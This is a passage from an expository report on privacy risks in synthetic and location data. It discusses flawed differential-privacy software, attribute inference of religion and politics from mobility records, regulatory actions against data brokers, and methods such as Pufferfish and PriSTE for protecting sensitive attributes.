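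$$\varepsilon_{\text{emp}} = \max\left\{\ln\frac{1-\bar\alpha-\delta}{\bar\beta},\ \ln\frac{1-\bar\beta-\delta}{\bar\alpha},\ 0\right\}$$

If an attack raises false alarms at most 5% of the time and misses the target at most 40% of the time, the ratio of its detection rate to its false alarm rate is at least $0.60/0.05 = 12$. The estimated lower bound on epsilon is therefore $\ln 12$, or about 2.5, so software with a stated epsilon of 1 does not meet its guarantee. An estimate below the stated epsilon is much weaker evidence that the software does meet it.

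The number of trained models limits how large an epsilon an audit can refute. Even if an attack makes no mistakes in 400 tests on each dataset, its true error rate could be as high as 0.9%, so the highest lower bound the formula can give for epsilon is 4.7. That is enough to refute a claimed epsilon of 1 but not 10. Refuting 10 with this formula would take about 81,000 tests on each dataset without a mistake, although a conversion designed for Gaussian noise needs far fewer.

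Most of these audits concern small tables because of the training time required. The slowest diffusion model in the 2025 trajectory study took 53 hours per run, so training it 10,000 times would take about 60 years.

### Errors in private software

Four of the six programs that Annamalai and colleagues audited leaked far more than their stated privacy guarantees allowed, even to an attacker who saw only the synthetic data. These programs read the list of categories or the range of values directly from the private table without adding noise. If only one resident gives her religion as Zoroastrian, the presence of that category reveals that she is in the data. The grid cell of the remote farmhouse would leak in the same way.

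One program, a GAN with noise on its discriminator, also reused the same random seed on every run, which made the noise predictable and removed all the protection. Another version of the same GAN had done well in a NIST competition, and experts had checked it for privacy errors. The audit still found a violation connected with early stopping, but only when the attacker could insert chosen gradients into the training.

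The measured leakage depended heavily on the strength of the attack. MST, a program that generates tables from noisy counts, had a stated epsilon of 4. An attacker with access to the trained model found leakage of at least 3.10, while attacks on the synthetic data alone measured 0.00. A company that ran only the weaker attacks might have concluded that the program leaked nothing.

A popular commercial test did even worse. It measures the distance from the target record to the closest synthetic record, based on the assumption that a leak will appear as a near-copy. In 24 experiments, an attack that compared many counts in the synthetic data found 16 violations, and the distance test found only seven of them. In the nine it missed, its AUC was about 0.5, while the other attack's was at least 0.95.

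Ganev, Annamalai and De Cristofaro (2024), in *The Elusive Pursuit of Reproducing PATE-GAN*, audited six versions of PATE-GAN, the model whose many discriminators vote with added noise. Some of the model's inventors wrote three of the versions. At a stated epsilon of 1, all six leaked more than that guarantee allows, both on a tiny dataset designed to expose errors and on real medical data. The attacker saw only the synthetic records.

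The researchers found 19 privacy violations and five other bugs in the code:

- Two versions had no separate discriminators at all and didn't track the privacy budget. A single network saw all the data.
- In another version, every discriminator saw the whole dataset, although the proof requires each to see a different part.
- One version multiplied where it should have divided, and another used Python's symbol for a bitwise comparison instead of the one for powers. In Python, `2 ** 3` is 8, but `2 ^ 3` is 1.
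- Four versions took the range of the data directly from the private records.

Two versions of PATE-GAN leaked heavily even though an accounting error made them overestimate epsilon, which should have made them safer. Ganev and colleagues suggest that PATE-GAN's privacy analysis may be flawed because it departs from the method it is based on, in which case correcting the code would not be enough to stop the leakage.

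A leak may also explain some of the model's reputation for usefulness. The original code has the user supply the exact number of records with each label in the private data. When those numbers were left out, classifiers trained on the model's synthetic credit-card data detected fraud no better than chance (AUC 0.50). Supplying them raised the AUC to 0.876, close to the published 0.874. If the label were religion, the synthetic data would reproduce the exact number of people of each faith in the private data, and removing one person would change one of those counts by exactly one.

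The auditors reported the bugs in June 2024, and by February 2025 nobody had fixed any of them. Two of the affected libraries each averaged more than 4,500 downloads a month. *A Consensus Privacy Metrics Framework for Synthetic Data* (2025) cites earlier tests in which software with a stated epsilon of only 0.1 leaked unpredictably and more than its guarantee allowed. The code therefore needs checking even when the stated epsilon is small.

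### Audits of synthetic text

Training a large language model thousands of times is impractical, so auditors plant invented records, called *canaries*, in the training data and try to detect their effects. They can run many tests on one model by planting many canaries in a single training run.

Auditors usually choose a strange piece of text as a canary, because models memorise oddities well. This works when the auditor can query the model, but not when only synthetic text is available. *The Canary's Echo* (2025) found that the stranger a canary is, the less it influences the synthetic text, because the model hardly ever writes anything like it. Ponomareva and colleagues describe the remedy, a canary with an ordinary beginning and an unlikely ending. For example, an invented email might start with a routine remark about a meeting and continue with words nobody would predict. The model is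 likely to write something similar to the ordinary beginning, and the unlikely ending makes any memorisation easier to recognise.

To detect the canary, an auditor can train a simple model of word sequences on the synthetic text and check whether it assigns the canary an unusually high probability. The auditor can also measure how closely the canary resembles the nearest synthetic texts. The researchers used these attacks to show that synthetic text can leak membership even to an attacker without access to the model that generated it.

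*Advancing the State-of-the-Art in Empirical Privacy Auditing* (2026) describes an audit that fine-tunes a second language model on the whole synthetic dataset, to detect traces of a record that may be spread thinly over many texts. Most earlier audits look for a copy or close paraphrase in individual synthetic texts. The new audit also uses a language model to write the canaries, with a setting that makes its word choice more random than usual. Engineers can read these canaries freely because they contain nobody's private data.

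All these audits test whether an attacker can tell a dataset with the target record from one without it. A pattern that both datasets share, such as the Friday peak, does not count as a leak, so a generator could reproduce the peak perfectly and still pass the strictest audit.

### Attribute inference and the imputation baseline

An attribute inference attack may succeed for three reasons: the attacker could have guessed the attribute without the release, the release revealed a pattern in the population, or the model memorized the target's own record. The attack's accuracy alone does not show which one applies.

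Jayaraman and Evans (2022), in *Are Attribute Inference Attacks Just Imputation?*, separate these effects by comparing attacks with *imputation*, the routine statistical practice of filling in a missing value from the other values in a record. Their imputation model is a neural network that the attacker trains on a separate sample of similar people, without access to the model under attack. Write $I$ for the accuracy of imputation alone, $A_{\text{out}}$ for the accuracy of an attack that also uses the release on people who were not in the training data, and $A_{\text{in}}$ for its accuracy on people who were. Then

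$$A_{\text{in}} = I + \underbrace{(A_{\text{out}}-I)}_{\text{pattern in the population}} + \underbrace{(A_{\text{in}}-A_{\text{out}})}_{\text{target's own record}} .$$

DP limits only what the target's own record contributes. Suppose an attacker would guess Alice's religion correctly 60% of the time if her record were left out of training. With her record included, an epsilon of 0.1 limits the success rate to 63.8% (leaving delta aside), and an epsilon of 1 limits it to 85.3%. Neither value limits the original 60%, which the attacker gets from a release trained without her record.

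Jayaraman and Evans tested attacks on classifiers using census and hospital data. Three existing attacks mostly did no better than always guessing the most common value. A fourth did better, but only about as well as imputation, on which it partly relied. The same comparison applies to attacks on generators, which they did not test.

The next, harder task was to pick the 100 people most likely to be Hispanic from 10,000 patients in Texas hospital records. About 28% of the patients were Hispanic, so random picks would be right about 28% of the time. The table shows how many of the 100 picks were correct, by the number of similar records the attacker already had.

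| Method | 5,000 records | 500 records | 50 records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imputation, without the classifier | 62% | 39% | 24% |
| Attack on the classifier's answers only | 28% | 28% | 28% |
| Attack on the classifier's internal neurons | 49% | 52% | 47% |

The neuron attack looks for neurons whose activity is most closely related to the sensitive value. It added little for an attacker with 5,000 records, who could already learn the pattern from them. An attacker with only 50 records did much better with the classifier than without it, because the classifier contained information about the population that the attacker lacked.

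The attack also found people whom imputation missed. On average, it confidently selected 76 patients whom the imputation model had rated as unlikely to be Hispanic, and 39 of them were Hispanic. Removing these patients' records and retraining the classifier did little to protect them, and training with DP did not substantially reduce the risk either. Jayaraman and Evans conclude that the classifier was revealing the distribution of the data and not individual training records. Most of the attack's success therefore did not depend on the target's record being in the training data.

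A synthetic dataset could help such an attacker even more directly. Someone with only 50 real records could train the imputation model on thousands of synthetic ones. If the synthetic records preserved the relationships between the columns, the attacker could approach the 62% that imputation reached with 5,000 real records. DP-SGD would reduce this benefit only to the extent that its noise damaged those relationships.

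The same question about the target's own record helps to interpret other experiments:

| Experiment | What the attacker used | What the attacker inferred | Was the target's own record needed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cormode | counts with DP noise | occupation and marital status | No. The attack was about as accurate for people left out of the counts. |
| Takagi and colleagues | synthetic trips from a DP-SGD generator | means of transport | Probably not. Speed and distance follow general patterns. |
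| Hu and colleagues | language models fine-tuned with DP-SGD | genres of invented authors | Largely yes. Only an author's own profile links that author to a genre. |
| Templ and colleagues | a synthetic survey without DP | marital status | Unclear. The 82% accuracy is for people in the original survey. |

The invented authors are the clearest case of an inference that DP should limit. Yet one model revealed most of their genres at an epsilon of 8, which allows a single record to multiply an attacker's odds by almost 3,000.

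### Property inference

*Property Inference Attacks Against GANs* (2021) is, by its own account, the first study of property inference attacks on GANs, and *PriSampler* (2023) extends them to diffusion models. In the basic attack, the attacker generates many records, uses a classifier to decide which have the property of interest, and uses their share to estimate the share in the training data.

No individual's record is necessary for this attack, so DP does not rule it out, although the noise may happen to distort the share.

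The share can also help with other attacks. *PriSampler* mentions membership inference and data extraction. The share can also help with attribute inference, because the employer's estimate in the Friday example starts from the share of Muslims in the town. The paper proposes a defence that changes how a diffusion model draws its samples, so that the synthetic records no longer show the true share. This can protect a published dataset, but someone who has the model could still sample from it in the ordinary way.

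## Real location data: how religion and politics have been read from it

Outsiders have used real location data to guess strangers' religion, and researchers have used it to study worship and politics across whole populations. These datasets recorded real movements, usually with names removed or replaced by codes, and none came from a generator trained with DP-SGD. They cannot show how often such a generator would expose anyone, but they do show what an attacker needs. Some inferences depend on the target's own record, which a correctly trained generator with user-level DP would protect, but others need only a general pattern and one outside sighting, like the employer's sighting of Alice.

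### Four points are enough

In 2013, Yves-Alexandre de Montjoye and colleagues found that four points, each a place and a time, could single out 95% of the people in a phone dataset. Suppose someone has seen Alice at her office on Monday, at a shop on Tuesday and at two other places. If only one trace in the data contains all four points, that trace is hers, and the rest of it shows where she goes on Fridays. Geotagged social media posts can also supply the points.

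That dataset covered 1.5 million people, and critics argued that people would be harder to single out in a larger one. One estimate put the share who could be singled out in a dataset of about 20 million at only 1%. Farzanehfar, Houssiau and de Montjoye (2021), in *The risk of re-identification remains high even in country-scale location datasets*, tested the objection on three months of phone records from a million people. The records gave locations to within about a square kilometre and times to the hour. Two points were enough to single out 69% of people, three points 93% and four 98%.

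Farzanehfar and colleagues' statistical model predicts that four points would single out 93% of people in a population of 60 million. They also derived lower limits of 22% with four points and 87% with five, which don't depend on the model but assume that people's traces are independent of one another. The 1% estimate came from a method that treats every trace as either unique or identical to exactly one other. When they used that method to predict the two-point figure for a million people from a sample of 200,000, they got 30%, but the true figure was about 70%.

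The share varies from place to place. *Re-Identification Risk versus Data Utility for Aggregated Mobility Research* found that four points single out nearly 75% of phone users in Shenzhen, China, where many people used their phones too rarely to leave many location records.

Someone must match a unique trace to known points to put a name to it, but that can be easy. Culnane, Rubinstein and Teague (2019), in *Stop the Open Data Bus, We Want to Get Off*, examined records from Melbourne's public transport cards released for a data competition in 2018. They first found their own cards, then identified a fellow traveller from a single shared journey and a stranger from his tweets. They warned that the data could expose vulnerable or sensitive groups.

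Language models can now do similar matching with text. According to PCWorld's *‘AI’ could dox your anonymous posts* (2026), researchers from ETH Zurich and the MATS fellowship gave a model people's Reddit posts about films, together with leaked Netflix data, and the model picked out specific users. The test concerned identity rather than religion, but linking an anonymous account to a name also links that name to everything the owner posted there about faith or politics.

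### New York's taxi drivers

The best-known inference of religion from location data used New York taxi records obtained through a freedom-of-information request. FlowingData's *Lessons from improperly anonymized taxi logs* (2014) reports that Chris Whong obtained and released data on about 173 million trips from 2013 onwards. The records, from the city's Taxi and Limousine Commission, gave the time and place of every pick-up and drop-off, the fare and the tip. Codes replaced the driver's licence number and the medallion number, which identifies the cab.

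The codes came from a hash function, which turns any input into a fixed-length string that is hard to reverse. But the same input always gives the same string, and there are so few possible licence numbers that a computer can hash them all and build a lookup table. The software engineer Vijay Pandurangan became suspicious when one driver appeared to be doing an impossible amount of business. That driver's code was the hash of the character "0", probably a placeholder for missing numbers. Pandurangan explained how easily others could undo the coding, and he linked the licence numbers to drivers' names.

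A post titled *Using NYC Taxi Data to identify Muslim taxi drivers*, online by January 2015, described how to pick out drivers whose breaks between trips shifted with Muslim prayer times, which follow the sun and so change during the year. Buchholz and colleagues write that a Reddit user "identified" practising Muslims in this way. Metcalf and Crawford (2016), in *Where are human subjects in Big Data research*, say only that the data could be used to "speculate" about who was devout. Their wording is fairer, since neither they nor Buchholz and colleagues report how many of the guesses were right.

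The link between breaks and faith was already public. The World's *For devout Muslim cabbies in New York City* (2013) described drivers who double-parked or gave up fares to pray on time, especially on Fridays. Each prayer took them 10 or 15 minutes. The starting probability that a driver was Muslim was also high. A press report from 2004, summarised by the Pluralism Project (2004), cites an estimate that half of the city's 40,000 taxi drivers were Muslim. If a pattern of breaks were four times as common among Muslim drivers as among others, observing it would raise the probability from 50% to 80%. The absence of such a pattern would reveal much less, because many Muslims do not stop work to pray.

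The taxi data also exposed passengers, although it contained no passenger names or codes. Gawker's *Public NYC Taxicab Database Lets You See How Celebrities Tip* describes how Anthony Tockar, a graduate student, looked up celebrities' rides using photographs of them getting in or out of cabs, in which the medallion number was often visible. He found trips by the actors Bradley Cooper and Jessica Alba. Metcalf and Crawford report that he also predicted the likely home addresses of people who frequented strip clubs. Someone could run the same search starting from a mosque or a party office.

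### Worship measured by phone

The economist Devin Pope assigned a religion to phones on a much larger scale. Pope (2024), in *Religious Worship Attendance in America*, used data from about 2.1 million US phones between April 2019 and February 2020. The data had no names and came from the company Veraset, according to BFI's *Religious Worship Attendance in America* (2024), a research brief on the study. The phones' owners had not stated their religion, so Pope inferred it in three steps:

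1. Detect when a phone enters one of about 480,000 places of worship, a figure that Pope gives in Chicago Booth's *Fewer people are church regulars than claim to be*.
2. Count the visit as worship only if it falls on that faith's main day, such as Sunday for a Baptist church or Saturday for a Seventh-day Adventist one. This excludes most visits for concerts or preschool.
3. Assign the phone to the religion whose places it visited most often on those days, or to "unaffiliated" if there were no such visits.

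The results differ sharply from what people say in surveys.

| Attendance | Phones | Survey answers |
|---|---|---|
| At least once a year | 73% | 46% |
| At least monthly | 21% | 30% |
| Weekly | 5% | 22% |

Pope counted people as weekly attenders if they made 36 visits in 47 weeks. Counting visits on any day of the week raises their share from 5% to 9%, still well below the survey figures. The higher yearly figure may include funerals and similar events, which the survey questions exclude.

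These figures are informative about populations, but the label is much less certain for an individual. About half of the phones entered a place of worship on its main day at least once but less than monthly, and a single wedding could determine the religion inferred for their owners. Some groups are also hard to detect, because Orthodox Jews do not use phones on the Sabbath and the data misses many congregations that meet in schools or rented rooms. In Pope's own survey, however, 87% of worshippers said they always or almost always bring their phones. Pope defends the phone-based measure against Lyman Stone's criticism in *Response from Devin Pope, on religious attendance* (2024).

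Once a phone has a religious label, the rest of its location trace provides information about believers. Pope estimated income from each phone's home area and compared how often worshippers and others visited strip clubs, liquor stores, tobacco stores, casinos and gyms. During the period, 0.9% of weekly worshippers went to a strip club, compared with about 2% of people who never or rarely attended services. He published only totals and averages, but a buyer of the same data could have applied his three steps to a single phone and kept the result.

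### Politics and the habits of groups

Inferring political views from location usually takes an extra step, because most people visit a party office far less often than believers visit a place of worship. Local election results can supply the missing information. In 2018, the economists Keith Chen and Ryne Rohla published a study in *Science* that combined phone locations with votes by precinct, the smallest US voting district. They found that Thanksgiving dinners were 30 to 50 minutes shorter when the guests came from precincts that favoured opposing parties. They had no record of how any guest had voted, so they used the majority vote in the guest's home precinct, which is often wrong for individuals but works for averages.

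A newer method learns how a group moves without knowing who belongs to it. Li, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Demographic-Conditioned Mobility Trajectories with Aggregate Supervision*, start with trajectories that carry no personal labels, visit totals for each region, and each region's population mix from the census. If groups behave the same way everywhere, a region's average is a weighted sum of the groups' averages:

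$$\nu(g) = \sum_d p(d\,|\,g)\,\mu(d)$$

Here $\nu(g)$ is the average for region $g$, $p(d\,|\,g)$ is the share of its residents who belong to group $d$, and $\mu(d)$ is the average for that group.

Suppose one district is 10% Muslim and another is 50%, and on Fridays 6.9% of residents in the first and 30.5% in the second stop near a mosque. The Muslim share differs by 40 percentage points and the visit rate by 23.6. If each group's visit rate is the same in both districts, the rate for Muslims is 59 points higher than for others (23.6 / 0.40). Solving for both groups gives 60% for Muslims and 1% for everyone else. The calculation uses each district's Muslim share but no individual's religion.

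The calculation works only if the districts' religious makeup differs enough. If the second district were 11% Muslim, the two visit rates would be only 0.6 points apart, and a small measurement error would make the answer badly wrong. Li and colleagues prove a general version of this limit. They tested their method on real trips labelled with traits such as age and gender. Its synthetic trips were 12% to 69% closer to each group's real movements than those of a model without group information. They did not test religion or politics, but the same equation applies to any trait whose regional shares are known, and election results give each party's share by region.

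### The trade in visits to places of worship

Companies sell the kind of data that Pope used, and the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer-protection law, has acted against several of them. Its longest case was against the data broker Kochava, which it sued in August 2022 over location data from hundreds of millions of phones. According to the FTC, as quoted in National Law Review, the data revealed people's movements, "including visits to sensitive locations such as health facilities and places of worship". The agency alleged that Kochava linked precise locations to names, home addresses, email addresses and phone numbers, according to Bloomberg Government's *FTC to Ban Kochava From Selling Sensitive Location Data* (2026).

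A federal court in Idaho dismissed the FTC's first complaint against Kochava in May 2023 but let the agency amend it, and allowed the amended case to proceed in February 2024. On 4 May 2026 the FTC and Kochava filed a proposed settlement, the FTC's *Stipulated Order for Injunction and Other Relief* (2026). Kochava neither admitted nor denied the allegations, as the law firm Willkie (2026) notes. The order runs for ten years from the day the court enters it, according to PPC Land's *FTC closes Kochava location data case with strict consent rules*.

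Under the terms described in Proskauer's *FTC Remains on the Location Data Beat* (2026), another law firm's analysis, Kochava and its subsidiary may sell or share sensitive location data only if they deal directly with the consumer, have the consumer's express consent, and use the data for a service the consumer asked for. They must keep a list of sensitive places, update it every quarter, and check that their suppliers obtained consent. In a separate class action, settled in November 2025, Kochava also accepted restrictions on using data for machine learning.

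IAPP's *A view from DC* describes these terms as broadly in line with the FTC's 2024 settlements with X-Mode, InMarket, Gravy Analytics and Mobilewalla. Proskauer notes that, unlike the Kochava order, comparable earlier orders last 20 years, so they remain in force in 2026. It also notes that their lists of sensitive places included some that the Kochava order omits, such as labour union offices. A visit to a union office can suggest a person's political views.

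Some brokers sold inferences about people as well as their locations. The FTC accused Gravy Analytics of selling characteristics derived from people's movements, including their political activities and religious viewpoints. The agency said Mobilewalla sold access to audience segments, lists of people grouped by presumed interests or traits. Andrew Ferguson, now the FTC's chairman, objected to parts of both settlements but agreed that a company breaks the law if it categorises data collected without consent and then sells the categories.

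On that reasoning, a privacy guarantee for the output would not be enough if a broker collected people's movements without consent and trained a generator on them. DP-SGD could limit what the synthetic trips reveal about each person, but the broker would still lack their consent. Some US states, including Virginia and Connecticut, have gone further than the FTC by banning the sale of precise location data, with limited exceptions.

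### European law

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers personal data but exempts anonymous data, which nobody must be able to use to identify a person, even with foreseeable advances in technology. An advisory body of European regulators proposed three tests for anonymity: whether someone can single out a person, link records about the same person, or infer something about a person. Farzanehfar and colleagues apply the first two to phone traces. They note that a United Nations data centre accepts a re-identification risk of at most 5%. Their lower limit for the risk, 22%, is more than four times that.

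The third test is harder to apply to synthetic data. If regulators read it as broadly as Dalenius's standard, no useful release could pass. If they count only inferences that depend on a person's own record, a DP generator with a small epsilon could pass while still reproducing the Friday peak.

The GDPR sets stricter rules for personal data that reveals religious beliefs or political opinions, even if the data doesn't state them. In 2022 the EU's Court of Justice considered a Lithuanian law that put officials' declarations of interests online, including some that named a spouse or partner. The court held that such data counts as sensitive if readers can deduce a person's sexual orientation from it. By the same logic, a record of Alice's weekly visits to a mosque would be sensitive even if it didn't contain the word "Muslim".

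This rule applies less clearly to a synthetic trip that belongs to nobody. But the employer's conclusion that Alice is Muslim is information about an identifiable person, whether he drew it from real or synthetic trips. The law may therefore restrict what he does with that conclusion even where it does not restrict the release of the data he used.

### Would a private generator have prevented it?

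The table assumes that the data holder had published only synthetic data, from a generator trained correctly with a small epsilon that covers everything one person contributed.

| Inference | Target's own record needed? | Outside knowledge used | Prevented by user-level DP? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding a phone user's trace | Yes | Four places and times | Yes |
| Finding a stranger's transport card in Melbourne | Yes | His tweets | Yes |
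| Guessing a taxi driver's religion from breaks | Yes | Prayer times | Yes, if the guarantee covers the driver |
| Looking up a celebrity's taxi ride | Yes | One photograph | Yes, if the guarantee covers the passenger |
| Assigning a religion to one phone | Yes | A map of places of worship | Yes |
| Measuring attendance by religion | No | The same map | No |
| Guessing someone's politics from a known address | No | Precinct results | No |
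| Learning a group's habits from regional totals | No | Census or election figures | No |

The two taxi rows require different guarantees because each trip involves two people. If 40,000 drivers shared the 173 million trips, each made about 4,300 on average. A guarantee for single trips would give almost no formal protection to a driver's pattern of breaks, so the guarantee has to cover all of a driver's trips together. But a passenger who takes a cab to the mosque every Friday may ride with 52 different drivers in a year. A driver-level guarantee covers each of those rides separately, not the habit as a whole. The commission could not have fixed this by grouping rides by passenger, because the data had no passenger codes.

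DP would have removed much of what the brokers were selling. An advertiser who wants to reach people who visited a certain church needs to reach their actual phones, so synthetic visitors are of no use. Synthetic data from a model trained with DP-SGD can replace personal data when the customer wants to know about a population, as Pope did, because noise that hides one phone among 2.1 million would barely change his totals.

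Protecting the taxi drivers' records would not have removed the connection between prayer times and breaks. Anyone who regularly saw a driver park near a mosque at those times could have guessed his religion, with or without the taxi data. Because the connection was already public, a synthetic version of the data would have added little to that guess.

None of the cases here documents harm from a general pattern alone, but that is weak evidence that such harm is rare. Pandurangan could prove his point by matching codes to names, and Tockar by matching rides to photographs. If an employer rejects Alice because of a pattern in synthetic data, there is no such match to find, and she may never learn why.

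## Methods that protect the sensitive attribute itself

Ordinary DP hides each rider's contribution to the Friday pattern but not the pattern itself. An agency that wants to hide the pattern too must first specify what to keep secret. The methods below protect different secrets: a fact about one person, a group's share, or a location.

### Naming the secret

Kifer and Machanavajjhala, who proved that privacy against every observer needs assumptions about the data, also devised a framework for stating those assumptions, called *Pufferfish*. As *Pufferfish Privacy Mechanisms for Correlated Data* (2016) explains, the publisher specifies the secrets, the pairs of secrets that an observer should be unable to tell apart, and a set of distributions that could plausibly have produced the data. Each distribution $\theta$ represents beliefs that an observer might hold. For every pair $(s_i, s_j)$,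 every $\theta$ and every output $\omega$, the algorithm $M$ must satisfy

$$\Pr[M(X)=\omega \mid s_i,\theta] \;\le\; e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(X)=\omega \mid s_j,\theta].$$

Here both the dataset $X$ and the noise are random, whereas DP treats the dataset as fixed. By Bayes' rule, the release can change the observer's odds between the two secrets by a factor of at most $e^{\varepsilon}$. The guarantee compares beliefs before and after the release, as Dalenius wanted, but it covers only the listed secrets and distributions.

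The choice of distributions matters as much as the choice of secrets. Suppose the secrets concern individual records, such as "Alice is Muslim", and the agency lists all distributions in which people's records are independent. *Composition for Pufferfish Privacy* (Bai, He and colleagues, 2026) points out that Pufferfish then becomes ordinary DP, so the employer can still make its inference. To prevent this, the agency has to treat the pattern behind that inference as the secret.

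*Attribute Privacy* (Zhang, Ohrimenko and Cummings, 2020) uses Pufferfish for this purpose. Its *dataset attribute privacy* hides a property of the people in the data, such as the share of a hospital's patients who have a disease, even if everyone knows how common the disease is nationally. Its *distributional attribute privacy* hides a property of the population from which the data came. An employer who wants to judge someone outside the dataset needs a pattern that holds in the population, so the distributional version is closer to what Alice would want.

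### Hiding 5% or 10%

Suppose an agency wants to hide whether 5% or 10% of a town's 10,000 residents attend Friday prayers. One person can change the number of worshippers by 1, but the secret changes it by 500. For a published number $F$ and a secret property $g$, Zhang and colleagues add Gaussian noise with variance

$$\sigma^2 = \left(\frac{c\,\Delta}{\varepsilon}\right)^2 - \mathrm{Var}(F \mid g), \qquad c=\sqrt{2\ln(1.25/\delta)} .$$

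Here $\Delta$ is the largest change in the expected value of $F$ when the secret changes. The formula subtracts the natural variation in $F$, which already hides part of the secret. The proof assumes that $F$ follows a normal distribution with the same variance for every value of the secret, which is roughly true of large counts.

The agency might publish the number of noon tram riders instead of the number of worshippers. If 30% of worshippers and 20% of other residents take that tram, it carries about 2,050 riders when worshippers make up 5% of residents and 2,100 when they make up 10%. The table uses an epsilon of 1 and a delta of $10^{-5}$.

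| Published number | What the noise hides | Change to hide | Standard deviation of the noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worshippers | one person's attendance | 1 | 4.8 |
| Worshippers | 5% or 10% | 500 | 2,422 |
| Noon tram riders | 5% or 10% | 50 | 239 |

Hiding the share of worshippers takes 500 times as much noise as hiding one person. The resulting error of 2,400 makes a count of 500 or 1,000 worshippers useless. The tram count remains usable, with an error of about 12%, because it depends only weakly on the secret. But this result relies on the assumption that 30% of worshippers and 20% of other people take the tram. If 60% of worshippers took it, the secret would change the tram count by 200, and the noise would need to be four times as large.

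Zhang and colleagues use an example with four people to show how much of the noise reduction comes from such assumptions. They publish how many of the four have a harmless trait and hide how many have a sensitive one. If the chance of the harmless trait is between 40% and 60% whether or not someone has the sensitive one, Laplace noise of scale $1/\varepsilon$ is enough. If the range is 30% to 70%, the scale doubles to $2/\varepsilon$. With no assumption, it is $4/\varepsilon$, the same scale DP needs to hide all four people at once.

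Their method for the distributional version also requires a model of how all the attributes depend on one another. *Protecting Global Properties of Datasets with Distribution Privacy Mechanisms* (2022) requires such knowledge only for the sensitive properties.

### Incomplete lists and repeated releases

If an agency hides only the share of worshippers, attendance at a party's branch meeting remains unprotected. The agency could try to list every possible secret, but *Multi-user Pufferfish Privacy* (2025) warns that protecting almost everything can make the data far less useful. *Making Sense of Private Advertising* (2025) finds that any minimally useful advertising system reveals something new about its audiences, and suggests attribute privacy as a way to control what leaks.

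Pufferfish has a further weakness that DP does not share. Two releases that are each perfectly safe can together reveal everything. Bai and colleagues prove this with an example, shown here for three people. An observer thinks that Alice, Bob and Carol each have a 50% chance of belonging to a faith, independently of one another. One release reveals only that Carol's answer matches Alice's but differs from Bob's. The other reveals only that an even number of the three belong. Neither release changes the odds for any individual, but together they show that Alice and Carol belong and Bob does not.

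To rule out such failures, the publisher needs DP after all. Bai and colleagues prove that if Pufferfish guarantees are to add up over repeated releases and survive post-processing, the algorithms must also satisfy inequalities like those of DP. They then show how to convert one guarantee into the other:

$$\varepsilon_{\text{Pufferfish}} = b\,\varepsilon_{\text{DP}} + a .$$

Here $b$ is the number of data entries most closely tied to the secret, and $a$ limits how much the secret can affect all the others. Suppose Alice's attendance is closely tied to that of nine relatives, so $b = 10$ including her own entry, and can change the probability of what the remaining records contain by a factor of at most $e^{0.2}$, so $a = 0.2$. A Pufferfish epsilon of 1 then requires a DP epsilon of $(1-0.2)/10 = 0.08$. A second release with the same noise raises the total Pufferfish epsilon to 1.8, since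 $a$ is added only once. If $a$ is actually 0.5, the guarantee for a single release weakens from a Pufferfish epsilon of 1 to 1.3.

### Protecting an event

People can also protect a secret before their phones share any data. Cao, Xiao and colleagues (2018), in *PriSTE*, let a user define a sensitive event as a logical formula about places and times. If $u^t$ is her location on day $t$ and $s_7$ is the map cell with a clinic, "visited the clinic this week" is

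$$(u^1=s_7)\ \lor\ (u^2=s_7)\ \lor\ \cdots\ \lor\ (u^7=s_7),$$

where $\lor$ means "or". The guarantee limits how much more likely the phone's reports can be if the event happened than if it didn't, again by a factor of $e^{\varepsilon}$.

Adding noise to each location separately does not ensure this. If a patient spends five days at the clinic and each report is off by about 500 metres along any given axis, the average of the five is off by only about 220 metres. PriSTE therefore checks each noisy location together with all earlier ones, as *Protecting Spatiotemporal Event Privacy in Continuous Location-Based Services* (2019) describes. If the reports would reveal too much about the event, the phone adjusts the noise. Checking every combination of places and times could take exponentially long, but Cao and colleagues found a method whose running time grows only in proportion to the number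 of conditions in the formula. They report that it worked well on real and simulated movement data.

The user still has to think of every sensitive event in advance. Cao and colleagues recommend combining event privacy with ordinary location privacy, which gives general protection against risks nobody listed. PriSTE deals better with clues from other places, because it assumes an attacker who knows the user's movement habits. But if the model of those habits omits a pharmacy that patients visit after the clinic, a report from the pharmacy can reveal the clinic visit. The guarantee also covers only one user's reports, so the weekly peak formed by hundreds of users can remain.

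### Removing places from the map

The FTC's orders require some data brokers to keep lists of sensitive places. An agency could use such a list to delete every stop at those places before publishing its data.

In the Friday example, 395 people stop on the mosque's block on a Friday and 100 on other weekdays. If the agency deletes the block's stops from the data, the records still show worshippers getting off at the nearby tram stop around noon and returning later, so the Friday peak reappears one street away. An empty block in a busy district also attracts attention.

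Merging the block with its neighbours works somewhat better. If the merged area has 2,000 stops on an ordinary weekday and 2,295 on a Friday, someone seen there on a Friday has a 13% chance of being one of the 295 extra visitors, compared with 75% on the original block. The agency could also average the block's counts over the five weekdays. The data would then show 159 stops a day and no peak, but planners could no longer use it to schedule Friday trams.

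A list based on a public map also omits unmarked places, such as a room above a shop where an unpopular group meets. Searching the private trips for such places would use an additional part of the privacy budget, and publishing the list would reveal what the search found.

Developers can build the exclusion of sensitive places into the generator, as Song and colleagues did in 2023 with a GAN that leaves out labelled regions. This approach still misses sensitive places that nobody labelled, and nearby streets can still give clues about the ones it leaves out. A filter applied to the finished trips is also easier to verify than a network that has learned to avoid certain places.

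### Blurring memorised trips

*diffGHOST* needs no list because it looks for trips that the generator has memorised. It compresses each real trip to four numbers and divides the space of possible values into boxes of similar trips. A diffusion model then generates trips for a chosen box. On GeoLife, *diffGHOST* used 4,096 boxes for 45,998 trips, or about 11 per box.

The test for memorisation compares each synthetic trip with the real trips in its box. If the nearest real trip is less than half as far away as the second nearest, the synthetic trip counts as memorised. When a box has too many memorised trips, the method adds noise to all the synthetic trips in that box and keeps them within a fixed radius of their average. The researchers call the result local k-anonymity, because an observer should be unable to tell which of the box's $k$ real trips a synthetic one came from.

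The test covered 100 boxes in each of two datasets. It flagged 18 boxes in a simulated world and 51 in GeoLife before noise was added, and none afterward. A large radius makes the trips chaotic, while a small one makes them all resemble the average trip. The error in the map of points more than doubled when the radius was reduced from a moderate setting to the smallest one tested.

The test can miss trips that reveal a person's religion. If Alice drives to the mosque every Friday, the two real trips nearest to a synthetic copy may both be hers. If they are 50 and 60 metres away, the ratio of the distances is 0.83 and the copy passes. The $k$ in the guarantee also counts trips, not people, and all of a box's trips may end at the same mosque. The researchers leave membership and attribute inference for future work.

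### More noise where the risk is higher

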